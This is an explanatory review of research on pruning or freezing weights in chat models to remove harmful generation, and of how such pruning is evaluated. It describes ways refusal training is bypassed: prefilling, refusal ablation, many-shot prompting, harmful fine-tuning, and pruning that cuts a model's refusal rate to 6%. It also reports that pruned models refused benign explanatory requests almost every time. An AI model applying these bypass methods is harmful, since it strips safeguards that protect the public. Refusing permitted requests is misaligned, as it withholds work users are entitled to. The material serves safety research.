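# Pruning or freezing weights to remove harmful generation from instruction-tuned language models, and what it costs on benign tasks

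## What pruning and freezing mean in a model trained to refuse

Pruning sets chosen weights in a language model, the adjustable numbers that determine what text it produces, to zero. Freezing keeps chosen weights from changing during further training. Engineers have pruned neural networks for decades to make them smaller, but in the last few years AI safety researchers have taken up both operations to reduce harmful outputs. Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for working malware, but that training mostly leaves the ability to answer in place. Pruning might remove some of that ability, and freezing might keep later training from weakening the refusal.

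Much of the current interest in pruning comes from *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* (first posted in April 2026 and since revised under a new title). In it, Orgad, Wei and colleagues reported that zeroing roughly 0.0005% of a model's weights sharply reduced harmful answers, even in tests that bypass refusal, with little loss on most ordinary benchmarks. In a model with eight billion weights, that is about 40,000 weights.

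### Weights, loss and gradients

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It generates an answer by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are built from a stack of layers. In each layer, a self-attention component brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron then transforms the result at each position. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta that appears throughout this research, has 32 such layers.

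Both components mostly multiply lists of numbers by matrices. For an input list x and an output list y, each output is a weighted sum, yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ, where the weight Wᵢⱼ is the entry in row i and column j of the matrix. Setting Wᵢⱼ to zero removes one term from the sum for yᵢ, so input j no longer directly affects output i through that matrix. All other weights stay the same.

Training needs a measure of how far the model is from producing the desired text. This is usually the loss, L = −log p(response | prompt), where p is the probability that the model assigns to a given response. The loss is zero when the model is certain to give that response and grows as the response becomes less likely. It doesn't measure whether the response is good, so a model that readily writes instructions for fraud has a low loss on those instructions.

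The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. A training step moves every weight a little way against its slope:

new Wᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼ − η · ∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The same slopes can be used to estimate how zeroing a weight would change the loss, which takes little computation. Pruning methods use this estimate, called the importance score, to select which weights to remove.

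### How a model learns to refuse

Most developers publish little about their training data, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage in the making of one family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. In pretraining, the models learned to predict the next token in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, much of it from the web. They then trained on 100 billion tokens weighted towards code, mathematics and general knowledge, and the version with seven billion weights trained on another 50 billion to learn to handle long documents. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text, including harmful text, but does not reliably follow instructions.

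Everything after that is post-training, which uses far less data. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) defines supervised fine-tuning, often called instruction tuning, as minimising the same loss as above on a curated set of instructions and responses. If some of the instructions are harmful and the matching responses decline them, the model learns to decline. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the Olmo 3 recipe, reports 2.1 million examples for this stage. CoCoNot, one of the safety datasets, supplies 10,957 of them.

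The next stage is preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. Olmo 3 uses a variant called direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, using the fine-tuned model as the reference. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), on safety training in many languages, shows how such pairs can teach refusal. The researchers sample several answers to a harmful prompt, and if these include both a natural refusal and an unsafe answer, the refusal becomes the chosen answer and the unsafe one the rejected answer. The recipe in *Alignment Pretraining* has about 150,000 pairs on all subjects.

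The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Some developers reward refusals at this stage, but according to Orgad and colleagues, Olmo 3's reinforcement learning does not train refusal any further.

In Olmo 3, nearly all of the measured gain in safety came during supervised fine-tuning, the first and simplest kind of refusal training. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured how often the seven-billion-weight model gave unsafe answers after each stage of training. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the rate fell from 39.0% in the base model to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning. Preference optimization then raised it, and the final model's rate was 3.9%. On a second set, AILuminate, the rate was 35.4% in the base model,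 4.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 9.8% in the final model. Latif and colleagues took one answer per request, so a difference of about one percentage point means little.

### Refusing and being unable

A model that refuses a harmful request may be unable to answer it, or it may be able to answer but not do so. The two look the same in ordinary use. Most of the evidence suggests that models given only the training described above are still able to answer.

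Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with their base models token by token and found that they differed mainly in the first few tokens of an answer. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with one of two stock refusal phrases 96.1% of the time. Its base model, which had no refusal training, answered harmfully in 68.6% of cases. Making the base model begin its answers with a short refusal phrase lowered that rate to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, which was most of the reduction that refusal training achieved on this test.

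Their explanation is that training doesn't push the model to change more than the opening of its answers. People writing examples for supervised fine-tuning do not write answers that begin by complying and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful continuation, so it is almost never penalized for it. Given a harmful beginning, the rest of a harmful answer therefore stays about as likely as it was in the base model.

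A test called prefilling exploits this by supplying the opening of a compliant answer, which the model then has to continue. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, prefilling raised chat models' share of harmful answers from near zero to over half. Newer models are also vulnerable. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) examined 50 open-weight models from six providers and obtained harmful answers from every one once prefilling had bypassed refusal. Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and after six training steps its rate of harmful answers had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. Those six steps are far more likely to have removed the model's refusal than to have taught it the content of the answers.

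Prefilling can underestimate a model's ability to produce harmful text, because the model may start to comply and then refuse halfway through. Refusal ablation avoids this by disabling refusal inside the model before the test. Orgad and colleagues use a procedure from *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which finds the weights that most support refusals and prunes them. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba, scored only 0.17 under prefilling on StrongREJECT, a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, but 0.64 when refusal was also ablated. Its low score under prefilling alone therefore reflected refusal rather than a lack of ability.

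A pruned model may give fewer harmful answers because pruning damaged its ability to write them, or only because it refuses more often. The combined test helps distinguish the two. If the harmfulness score stays low after refusal ablation, increased refusal is a less likely explanation. The test is not conclusive, because ablation is itself a form of pruning and does a little damage of its own, and because a model that gives few harmful answers in two tests might give more in a third.

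### What the two operations allow

To prune a weight Wᵢⱼ, the developer sets it to zero once. To freeze it, the developer multiplies its slope by zero at every training step, so the weight keeps the value it had. Pruning alone doesn't protect against later training, because a weight at zero usually still has a slope, and the next round of fine-tuning can move it away from zero.

The simplest intervention is to prune the harmful-generation weights from a finished chat model, without retraining it. These are the weights that score high for producing harmful answers and are not among the most important for benign ones. The second condition is meant to protect utility, the model's performance on ordinary tasks. Researchers often use accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, as a proxy for utility.

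Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as dangerous medical advice, may make it misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. A developer could try to repair the damaged model by looking for the weights behind that behaviour and zeroing them. Orgad and colleagues instead used pruning as prevention. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on the bad data, used the copy's answers to choose which weights to remove, pruned the original, and then fine-tuned the pruned model. This requires some idea in advance of what the bad data will look like.

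Freezing usually targets the refusal weights instead, which score high for declining harmful requests and which earlier papers call safety-critical. Researchers freeze them because fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when nobody intends it to. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes the common case, in which a company fine-tunes a model on data from its own field and the model then refuses harmful requests much less often. *RefusalGuard* (2026) traces the loss to drift in the internal patterns of activity that carry refusal. If training weakens refusal by changing certain weights, freezing those weights should help. Researchers have tried freezing individually chosen weights and also a whole band of neighbouring layers, a method that *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) tests. Even if freezing fully preserved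 refusal, the model could still write the harmful answer for anyone who got past the refusal.

A developer can also combine the two operations by pruning the harmful-generation weights and then freezing them at zero during any later training. This blocks the most obvious way for the ability to return, though training may restore it through other weights. The developer must also control the training run, as a company does when it fine-tunes models on its own servers. Someone who has downloaded the weights can train them without the freeze. Orgad and colleagues do not report holding pruned weights at zero when they fine-tune their pruned models, so their recovery results apply to pruning without freezing.

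### From compression to harmful generation

Pruning began as a way to shrink networks. Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla published *Optimal Brain Damage* in 1989, and for most of the next three decades researchers looked for weights that a network could do without. In 2024, Wei and colleagues looked for the weights that refusal depends on. Removing about 3% of the weights in the Llama-2 chat models raised the success rate of harmful requests from zero to over 90%, while average accuracy on six ordinary tasks fell from 0.58 but stayed above 0.5. They took this as an explanation of why refusal is so brittle. They also found that freezing the weights they had identified gave little protection against fine-tuning, and suggested that future work could prune regions that might be "explicitly harmful". The 2026 study, which shares two authors with the earlier one, pursued this idea and pruned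 for harmful generation itself, using a procedure that its revised version calls Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning (B-TAP).

Orgad and colleagues use B-TAP to learn which abilities fail together and which survive when others are lost, and they write that their results "provide insight rather than a deployable defense". Their main experiments cover models with 8 to 32 billion weights. They say that practical use would require going beyond that range, dealing with side effects on harmless topics close to harmful ones, and fitting the method into existing safety training. Their caution seems right, because pruning can reveal a lot about how a model works and still be a poor safeguard if it damages too much else or if a short course of fine-tuning reverses it.

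Evaluating any of these interventions means testing whether it reduces harmful output, even when refusal is bypassed, what other abilities it weakens, and whether the harmful ability can return.

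## How harmful-generation weights are identified

To find harmful-generation weights, B-TAP scores the weights in a model's layers twice, once on harmful answers and once on benign ones. The score comes from SNIP, a criterion for pruning networks that Namhoon Lee and colleagues published in 2019. Orgad and colleagues made one change to it: they kept a plus or minus sign that earlier work had dropped.

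### The example answers

The harmful prompts come from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful instructions. Orgad and colleagues used 412 of them for scoring and another 100 to choose the method's settings. They needed a compliant answer to each prompt, so they ablated refusal in a copy of the model and used that copy to generate the answers. For base models, they took the first ten tokens of an answer from the refusal-ablated copy of the matching chat model and used the base model to generate the rest.

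Using the model's own answers probably matters. If the answers came from another source, part of the loss would come from unfamiliar phrasing, and weights that affect style would also score highly.

The benign examples are 412 instructions from a version of Alpaca, a general-purpose dataset, from which Wei and colleagues had removed anything related to safety. Each instruction is paired with the dataset's answer rather than the model's own. In early tests, 412 examples worked better than 128, and larger samples brought no meaningful improvement.

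### Scoring a weight

The exact way to measure how much a harmful answer depends on one weight is to set that weight to zero, run the model again and measure the change in its loss on the answer. Repeating this for every weight in a model with eight billion weights would take eight billion runs. The gradient of the loss can be used to estimate the change for all the weights at once.

For a small change δ in the weight,

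L(W + δ) ≈ L(W) + δ · ∂L/∂W

This is a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the loss as a straight line around the weight's current value. Zeroing the weight means choosing δ = −W, which gives

change in loss ≈ −W · ∂L/∂W = −I, where I = W · ∂L/∂W

If the importance score I is negative, the weight contributes to the harmful answer, so zeroing it raises the loss and makes the answer less likely. If the score is positive, zeroing the weight makes the answer more likely.

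B-TAP averages this score over all 412 harmful answers. Because the score keeps its sign, the average equals the weight times the slope of the average loss, so B-TAP does not have to store a separate slope for each answer.

Wei and colleagues, like most users of SNIP, took the absolute value on each example and averaged afterwards:

I = average of |W · ∂L/∂W|

Ignoring the sign of a weight's score makes sense for compression, where the engineer wants to remove weights without changing the loss in either direction. But an unsigned score is a poor guide to which weights produce harmful answers, because a weight that strongly suppresses them scores as high as one that strongly supports them. In a talk to the Bau Lab, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, Orgad (2026) said that keeping the sign had proved very important in practice for finding weights specific to harmful content.

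Orgad and colleagues also tested whether the sign of the score matters by pruning the opposite end of the ranking, the weights with the most positive scores on harmful answers. This reduced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on harmful requests from 85% to 6%. Pruning can therefore make a model more or less harmful, depending on which end of the same ranking it removes.

On the benign examples, B-TAP goes back to the absolute value, so that it protects any weight with a strong influence on ordinary answers. Orgad and colleagues also consider the sign of a benign score noisier and harder to interpret. If a weight scores −3 on half of the benign answers and +3 on the other half, its signed average is zero, even though zeroing it would damage half of the answers. Averaging the absolute values gives 3, which reflects that influence. Cancellation is useful on the harmful examples because it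 lowers the ranking of weights that support some harmful answers and work against others. Orgad and colleagues report that signed scores for pruning and unsigned scores for protection gave the best trade-off of the combinations they tried.

### Subtracting the weights that benign answers need

A harmful answer has to be grammatical, stay on the subject and often continue a numbered list, and so does a recipe. Many of the weights that support it will therefore support everything else the model writes. B-TAP deals with this by taking a set difference:

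S(p, q) = S_harm(q) − S_benign(p)

B-TAP prunes the weights that are in S_harm(q) but not in S_benign(p). S_harm(q) is the fraction q of weights with the most negative harmful scores, and S_benign(p) is the fraction p with the largest absolute benign scores.

Wei and colleagues introduced this subtraction step in their search for refusal weights. When they skipped it and pruned the 0.01% of weights that scored highest for refusal, Llama-2-7B-Chat stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. That is a very poor average, because several of the tasks are yes-or-no questions, on which guessing gets about half right.

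An invented model with six weights shows the whole procedure. Let q pick out three weights and p pick out two.

| Weight | Value W | Slope of harmful loss | Harmful score I | Benign score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.40 | 0.05 | pruned |
| B | −0.9 | 0.6 | −0.54 | 0.62 | candidate, but protected |
| C | 0.2 | −1.5 | −0.30 | 0.03 | pruned |
| D | 0.7 | 0.9 | +0.63 | 0.10 | kept |
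| E | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.04 | 0.35 | kept |
| F | 1.2 | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.02 | kept |

Weights B, A and C have the three most negative harmful scores. B and E have the two largest benign scores, so B-TAP spares B and prunes only A and C. The estimated rise in the harmful loss is 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70. Since the loss is a negative logarithm, this makes the harmful answer about half as likely. Pruning the small weight C has a considerable effect, whereas pruning F, the largest of the six, would have little effect because the loss barely responds to it.

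If the method ignored sign and ranked weights on the harmful side by absolute value, the top three would be D, B and A, and after subtraction it would prune D and A. The estimated change in the loss would then be 0.40 − 0.63 = −0.23, making the harmful answer about a quarter more likely than before pruning.

### How many weights are left

Orgad and colleagues searched for p and q separately for each model, weighing harmfulness against TriviaQA accuracy. The subtraction left about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights to prune. The counts below assume models with 8, 15 and 33 billion weights.

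| Model | p | q | Protected | Candidates | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.07% | 0.004% | 5.6 million | 320,000 | 40,000–80,000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.01% | 0.001% | 1.5 million | 150,000 | 75,000–150,000 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.007% | 0.0007% | 2.3 million | 230,000 | 165,000–230,000 |

The upper figure for the largest model is below 0.001% of its weights because the subtraction can only remove candidates. Orgad and colleagues give Llama's q as 4 × 10⁻⁵, which must be a fraction because as a percentage it would select only about 3,200 weights, far fewer than they pruned.

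These weights are spread thinly across the model. In a talk to the Bau Lab, Orgad said that the method prunes every attention and multi-layer perceptron matrix, usually removing 100 weights or fewer from each. Llama-3.1-8B has 224 such matrices, each with 4 million to 59 million weights, and the final share of weights pruned equals an average of 180 or more per matrix. Orgad's figure may be approximate, or it may refer to earlier settings.

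In Llama, the subtraction seems to have discarded most of the candidates. The setting q selects about 320,000 weights, or 280,000 if it applies only to the matrices inside the layers, and only 40,000 to 80,000 of them remained. Roughly 70% to 88% of the weights that most support harmful answers were therefore also among the 0.07% most important for benign answers. If the two rankings were unrelated, the overlap would be about 0.07%, or 200 weights.

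This is an estimate from rounded figures. Orgad has posted all three pruned models on Hugging Face, so anyone can settle it by comparing them with the originals and counting the new zeros. The same arithmetic suggests that subtraction removed at most half of the candidates in the 14-billion-weight Qwen model and at most about 30% in the larger Qwen model. Llama's p protects a share of the model seven to ten times as large as in the Qwen models, so the difference doesn't show that Llama mixes the two abilities more than Qwen does.

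If the estimate for Llama is right, most of the weights that contribute most to a harmful answer are general-purpose ones. This is not very surprising, because the loss counts every token of the answer and most of those tokens are ordinary words. The pruned set is small partly because of the choice of p and q, and it is distinct from benign ability partly because the method excludes weights that also matter for benign tasks. Its size is therefore weak evidence of how much of the model takes part in writing a harmful answer. The better evidence for a specialised set of weights is that pruning so few of them changes the model's behaviour so much.

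The general-purpose weights also stay in the model after pruning, which may make the harmful ability easier to restore. In Llama, p protects only the top 0.07% of weights for benign tasks, and a weight just below that cutoff can be pruned just as readily as one with no benign role.

### Other ways of choosing

Wei and colleagues looked for refusal weights in the Llama-2 chat models with several methods besides SNIP. One was Wanda, another score from research on compression, which needs no slopes:

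Iᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

Xⱼ is the list of values that input j takes over all the tokens of the example responses, and ‖Xⱼ‖ is its length, the square root of the sum of squares. Zeroing a single weight Wᵢⱼ changes output i by Wᵢⱼxⱼ at each token, so the overall size of the change across all tokens is exactly |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖. But this product measures the change in one layer's output, not in the final answer, so it doesn't show whether the change would make a harmful answer more or less likely. A signed version of B-TAP built on Wanda would need something more. In early experiments SNIP did slightly better than Wanda, so Wei and colleagues used only SNIP with the set difference.

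They also ranked each weight only against others in the same row of its matrix, and the best values of p and q were around 5%. B-TAP must rank weights over larger groups, such as whole matrices, because 0.004% of a row of 4,096 weights is about a sixth of one weight. Orgad and colleagues say that the 2024 approach to removing refusal prunes about 2,600 times as many weights as their own.

A third method, ActSVD, works with directions in a layer's output instead of individual weights. It passes the example responses through a layer and collects the outputs, WX. A singular value decomposition, WX ≈ USVᵀ, then finds the directions in which those outputs are largest and stores them, in order, as the columns of U. Keeping only the top r directions gives

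Ŵ = UUᵀW

which reproduces the layer's outputs on those examples as closely as any matrix limited to r directions can. To isolate refusal, Wei and colleagues did this once on refusals and once on benign answers, and subtracted from W the matrix

ΔW = (1 − Πᵘ) Πˢ W

Here 1 is the identity matrix, Πˢ keeps only the most important directions for refusal, and Πᵘ does the same for benign answers. The factor (1 − Πᵘ) replaces the set difference by cancelling any part that points in a benign direction. In one setting, removing six refusal directions while keeping 96 benign ones made Llama-2-7B-Chat comply with 71% of harmful requests, and its accuracy on ordinary tasks stayed at 0.58. Without the projection, removing just the most important direction cut accuracy to 0.38. ActSVD changes many weights slightly instead of zeroing a few, so it is not strictly pruning, and the directions it finds are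 hard to freeze.

Probing did worse than the set difference. A probe is a simple classifier that distinguishes harmful instructions from harmless ones using the activity of one part of the model, here one of its 1,024 attention heads. Probes on more than half of the heads were over 95% accurate. Pruning the best-scoring heads removed refusal less cleanly for the same loss of model accuracy. Information about harmfulness is present almost everywhere in the model, and a head can carry it without contributing much to the decision to refuse.

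All of these methods look for refusal. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, came closer to B-TAP's goal, since they wanted to delete a skill. They chose coding as a harmless stand-in for dangerous abilities, and they pruned neurons instead of weights. A neuron in a multi-layer perceptron is one of its internal values, z, and deleting it means zeroing every weight that leads into it or out of it. They measured a neuron's importance on a dataset D by its average absolute activity,

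I(D, n) = average of |z| over D

and ranked neurons by a ratio:

score(n) = I(D_forget, n) / (I(D_retain, n) + ε)

D_forget contains examples of the skill to delete, D_retain contains everything else, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The researchers also tried three other measures of activity, including its standard deviation, and found average absolute activity the most reliable.

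A ratio handles borderline cases more gradually than a set difference, because greater benign importance always lowers a weight's score and there is no cut-off. However, a neuron that contributes very little on either dataset can rank high if it contributes even less on the benign one. In the six-weight example, dividing the size of each harmful score by the benign score would put C (10) ahead of A (8), although A contributes more to the harmful answer.

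Pochinkov and Schoots pruned 2% of the neurons at a time and rescored the rest after every step. In OPT-6.7B, the largest of Meta's OPT models they tested, pruning that reduced accuracy on code by about 80% also reduced accuracy on general text by about 20%. When the loss on general text was limited to 5%, accuracy on code fell by about 35%. This is much less selective than what B-TAP reports for harmful answers, but the two results are hard to compare because coding is a very broad skill and OPT had no refusal training. Selectivity also depended on how similar the two datasets were, since Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text.

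They chose neurons because they wanted to know whether a model's abilities can be separated, not how sparse the model could become. Abilities that separate at the level of neurons would suggest that the model contains something like modules. Removing whole neurons is less precise than removing individual weights. Deleting one such neuron in Llama-3.1-8B zeroes 12,288 weights, so the most weights B-TAP may remove from that model would amount to only three to six of its roughly 459,000 neurons. Because B-TAP chooses individual weights, it can cut one of a neuron's inputs and keep the other 4,095.

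### What the scores can miss

The Taylor approximation is reliable only for small changes, and setting a weight to zero may not be a small change. For example, suppose a single weight W decides between two tokens, giving the harmful one a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−W)). At W = 5, that probability is 99.3%, the loss is 0.007, and the slope of the loss is about −0.007, so the approximation predicts that zeroing the weight will raise the loss by 0.03. The probability actually falls to 50% and the loss rises by 0.69, about twenty times the estimate. The slope is shallow because the model already gives the harmful token nearly all the probability. This could be a particular problem for B-TAP, which scores the model on answers written by a near-copy of it, because a model tends to assign high probability to its own text.

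Integrated gradients is a known remedy. Bau Lab's *Week 7* course notes describe it for a model's inputs. The method combines the slopes along a path from a baseline to the actual value, so it detects importance even where the final slope is zero. Applied to the weight above with a baseline of zero, it would give the correct rise of 0.69, but it would need many passes through the model for every example, whereas B-TAP needs one.

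Even exact scores would miss weights that back each other up. If two weights, each equal to 5, support the same token, zeroing either one raises the loss by less than 0.01, but zeroing both raises it by 0.69. A method that scores weights one at a time would rank both as unimportant. Pochinkov and Schoots rescored after each step partly because pruning one part of a model can activate a backup. B-TAP scores the intact model once and prunes everything together, so it may leave some backups in place.

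It is also unclear how well the linear approximation holds in practice. If it were accurate, halving the selected weights would have half the effect of zeroing them. Orgad tried multiplying them by numbers between 0 and 1, saw nothing interesting, and argued that zero is special because it stops information from flowing. The approximation gives no reason for zero to be special. Orgad gave no figures for this test, but it suggests that the scores are better at ranking weights than at predicting the effect of pruning them. A decent ranking may be enough for B-TAP, since pruning random weights of similar size had almost no effect and pruning the next-ranked weights had a weaker effect than pruning the top ones.

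The ranking also depends on the examples. When Orgad and colleagues scored weights on a single category of harm, they required at least 50 prompts, because smaller sets often led to pruning that damaged utility. The benign examples come from Alpaca, which consists mostly of short general instructions. A weight that matters for an ordinary task Alpaca hardly covers gets a low benign score, so B-TAP will prune it if it also matters for harmful answers.

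The formatting of the prompts and answers can also affect which weights are chosen. Chat models normally receive text inside a template, a set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Orgad and colleagues found the method substantially more effective when they left the markers out and scored the model on plain text. Their hypothesis, which is plausible, is that the markers make the scores favour weights that process the template over those that produce harmful content.

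The procedure also works better for some behaviours than others. When Orgad and colleagues applied the same signed scoring to refusals, pruning the weights that most supported them did not properly remove refusal, but pruning the weights that most suppressed harmful answers did. A low score on a set of examples therefore suggests that a weight produces the behaviour, but confirming this requires pruning the weight and testing the model.

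## What a lower harmfulness score shows

Researchers test whether pruning worked by sending the pruned model harmful requests and scoring its answers. They use several scoring methods, which can give different results for the same answer. These differences matter more for pruned models than for intact ones, because a pruned model often produces text that is neither a refusal nor useful to the person asking.

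### Four ways to score an answer

The simplest measure is to check each answer for phrases that refusals usually contain, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". An answer with none of these phrases counts as a successful attack, and the attack success rate is the share of such answers. Orgad and colleagues use a list of such phrases to measure how often a model refuses. This works well on stock refusals, but it only detects whether the phrases are present, so a nonsensical answer without them also counts as a successful attack.

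Some researchers add a classifier that evaluates the content of the answer. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* gives each answer a refusal score from a phrase list and a separate safety score from a classifier. Llama-Guard, a family of classifiers from Meta, is commonly used for the safety score. It takes the request and the answer together and labels the answer safe or unsafe. Because there are only two labels, a vague answer on a forbidden subject can get the same label as a detailed one.

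StrongREJECT, the main measure in research on B-TAP, gives credit for detail. A language model acting as the judge first decides whether the answer refuses. It then rates how convincing and how specific the answer is, each from 1 to 5. If r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and c and s are the two ratings, the score is

(1 − r) × (c + s − 2) / 8

An explicit refusal scores 0 whatever its ratings. An answer that does not refuse scores 1 if both ratings are 5, and 0.25 if both are 2. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reprints the judge's instructions, which are to err towards higher scores, so an answer on the border between 4 and 5 should get a 5. Orgad and colleagues use an automated classifier that can return any value between 0 and 1, so their scores for single answers need not match the values this formula can produce.

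Published results are averages over many requests. An average of 0.25 could mean that the model answered every request poorly or, much more worryingly, that it answered a quarter of them very well and refused the rest.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), which introduced the measure, found that it agreed with human judges better than several other automated methods. Those methods rated attacks as considerably more successful than people did, partly because attacks that get past refusal also tend to make the model's answers worse. A low score under attack may therefore reflect damage from the attack itself, so a pruned model's score means little without the unpruned model's score on the same test.

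Orgad and colleagues use a fourth measure for models that they fine-tuned on harmful examples. Command A, a language model from Cohere, rates from 1 to 10 how useful an answer would be to a malicious user. In prefilling tests, where the experimenters supply the opening of the answer, Command A rates only what the tested model adds, so that information already in the opening doesn't raise the score.

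### Where the measures disagree

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* scored 91,090 answers to harmful requests with both a list of refusal phrases and Llama-Guard. The two methods disagreed on 9,653 answers, about one in ten. In 92% of these cases, the answer contained no refusal phrase but Llama-Guard rated it safe. The other 8% contained a refusal phrase but Llama-Guard rated them unsafe, which can happen when a model apologises and then complies.

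The researchers examined 1,800 answers from models that they had fine-tuned on harmful data with some layers frozen. Of these, 535 were safe but contained no refusal phrase. A repetition check found that only one of the 535 had broken down into repeated text. Their median length was 55 words, and two thirds contained an explicit legal or ethical warning. Most were therefore readable answers that avoided the harmful content without declining in the usual words. The phrase list alone would have counted all 535 as successful attacks.

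Pruned models cause a different problem for phrase lists. Orgad and colleagues ran many-shot tests, which measure whether a model keeps refusing after reading a long series of examples in which an assistant complies. Some of the pruned models' answers were degenerate, and keyword scoring counted them as successful attacks. A model can therefore look more harmful under this measure the more pruning has broken its answers. Orgad and colleagues caution that Llama-Guard's ratings can also mislead in these tests.

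StrongREJECT should give broken text a low score, since it is neither convincing nor specific. It is more likely to overrate an answer that has the right form but no substance. Orgad and colleagues found examples of this after fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmful data. Asked for a tool that writes fake business reviews, the unpruned model listed the tool's features and scored 0.95, while the pruned model gave little more than a name and a one-sentence description and scored 0.81. Asked for a poem praising a genocide, the unpruned model wrote one and scored 0.36, while the pruned model wrote a poem condemning the genocide and scored 0.47.

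These are selected examples, so they don't show how often StrongREJECT makes such mistakes. In both, StrongREJECT rated the pruned model as more harmful than it was, so correcting the mistake would make pruning look more effective.

StrongREJECT is still a reasonable choice as the main measure. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared several evaluators and found that the choice of evaluator can change whether an attack is judged to have worked. StrongREJECT performed well on both of the study's datasets. The other leading method, JADES, breaks the harmful request into smaller criteria and scores the answer on each. A classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, was also competitive. But an evaluator that is accurate on fluent text may be less accurate on a damaged model's output, so it helps when researchers also read the answers.

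### Results on held-out prompts

Orgad and colleagues used AdvBench both to score weights and to choose settings, so a fair test needs other requests. They used five of the 11 categories of harmful requests in HEx-PHI: malware, physical harm, privacy violation, adult content and hate speech. The revised study also includes held-out prompts from HarmBench.

Pruning lowered the StrongREJECT scores of all three main models under both prefilling and refusal ablation, but it did not lower Llama's score in the many-shot test with 16 examples, where the pruned model scored 0.245 and the unpruned model scored 0.218. The difference of 0.027 is too small to show that pruning made Llama worse, because Orgad and colleagues put the standard error of a 150-prompt evaluation at roughly 0.05, but there is no sign of an improvement either. With 256 examples, pruned Llama still scored 0.239.

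One reason may be that the unpruned model's score was already low, so pruning had less to remove. That can't be the whole explanation, because pruned Llama scored only 0.04 in a prefilling test on AdvBench prompts. The same model produced more harmful material in the many-shot test, which didn't alter its weights or supply the start of its answer.

One guess is that the examples in the prompt provide some of the structure and wording that the pruned weights would otherwise have contributed. Another is that B-TAP, which scores weights on answers to single requests, misses weights that matter mainly when the model imitates a pattern earlier in the prompt.

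### More refusal or less ability

With prefilling on AdvBench, pruning cut Llama's harmfulness score from 0.55 to 0.04 and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's from 0.17 to zero. But the same pruning also raised Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests without prefilling, from 85% to 99%.

The pruned models also refused safer requests more often. When Orgad and colleagues asked the models only to explain why a request was harmful, the unpruned Llama refused half the time and the pruned one refused every time. Pruning raised Qwen's refusal rate from 1% to 99%. Prefilling therefore has to overcome a stronger tendency to refuse in a pruned model than in the original, so the test may understate the pruned model's ability more than the original's.

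We can roughly estimate how much of a lower harmfulness score extra refusal could explain. In their search over settings, Orgad and colleagues found that 35% of unpruned Llama's answers under prefilling contained a refusal or a warning. The average StrongREJECT score over all the answers was 0.58. If that 35% all scored zero, the other 65% averaged 0.89.

At the best setting that lowered TriviaQA accuracy by no more than five percentage points, pruning raised the flagged share to 59% and reduced the average score to 0.05. If only the flagged share had changed, the score would have been 0.89 × 0.41, or about 0.37. The increase in flagged answers therefore accounts for at most about two fifths of the drop, and less if some of those answers scored above zero.

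Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct seems to provide even clearer evidence of lost ability. Its score fell from 0.21 to 0.01, while the share of its answers flagged for refusals or warnings barely moved, from 87% to 88%. However, these figures also show a weakness in the phrase list. Before pruning, only 13% of the answers were unflagged. Even if each had scored the maximum of 1, they would have contributed only 0.13 to the average, so at least 0.08 must have come from flagged answers. Evidently, some answers included a warning but still gave harmful material.

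Those answers could have become outright refusals after pruning without changing the flagged share. So even a nearly unchanged count from the phrase list doesn't show whether the model lost the ability to answer or began to decline more firmly.

Refusal ablation is the decisive test here because it disables refusal, which pruning may have strengthened. Zeroing more weights is unlikely to restore an ability that pruning has destroyed, so a pruned model that writes detailed harmful answers after ablation almost certainly kept the ability through pruning. If its harmfulness score stays low, it is still unclear whether pruning removed that specific ability or damaged the model more broadly.

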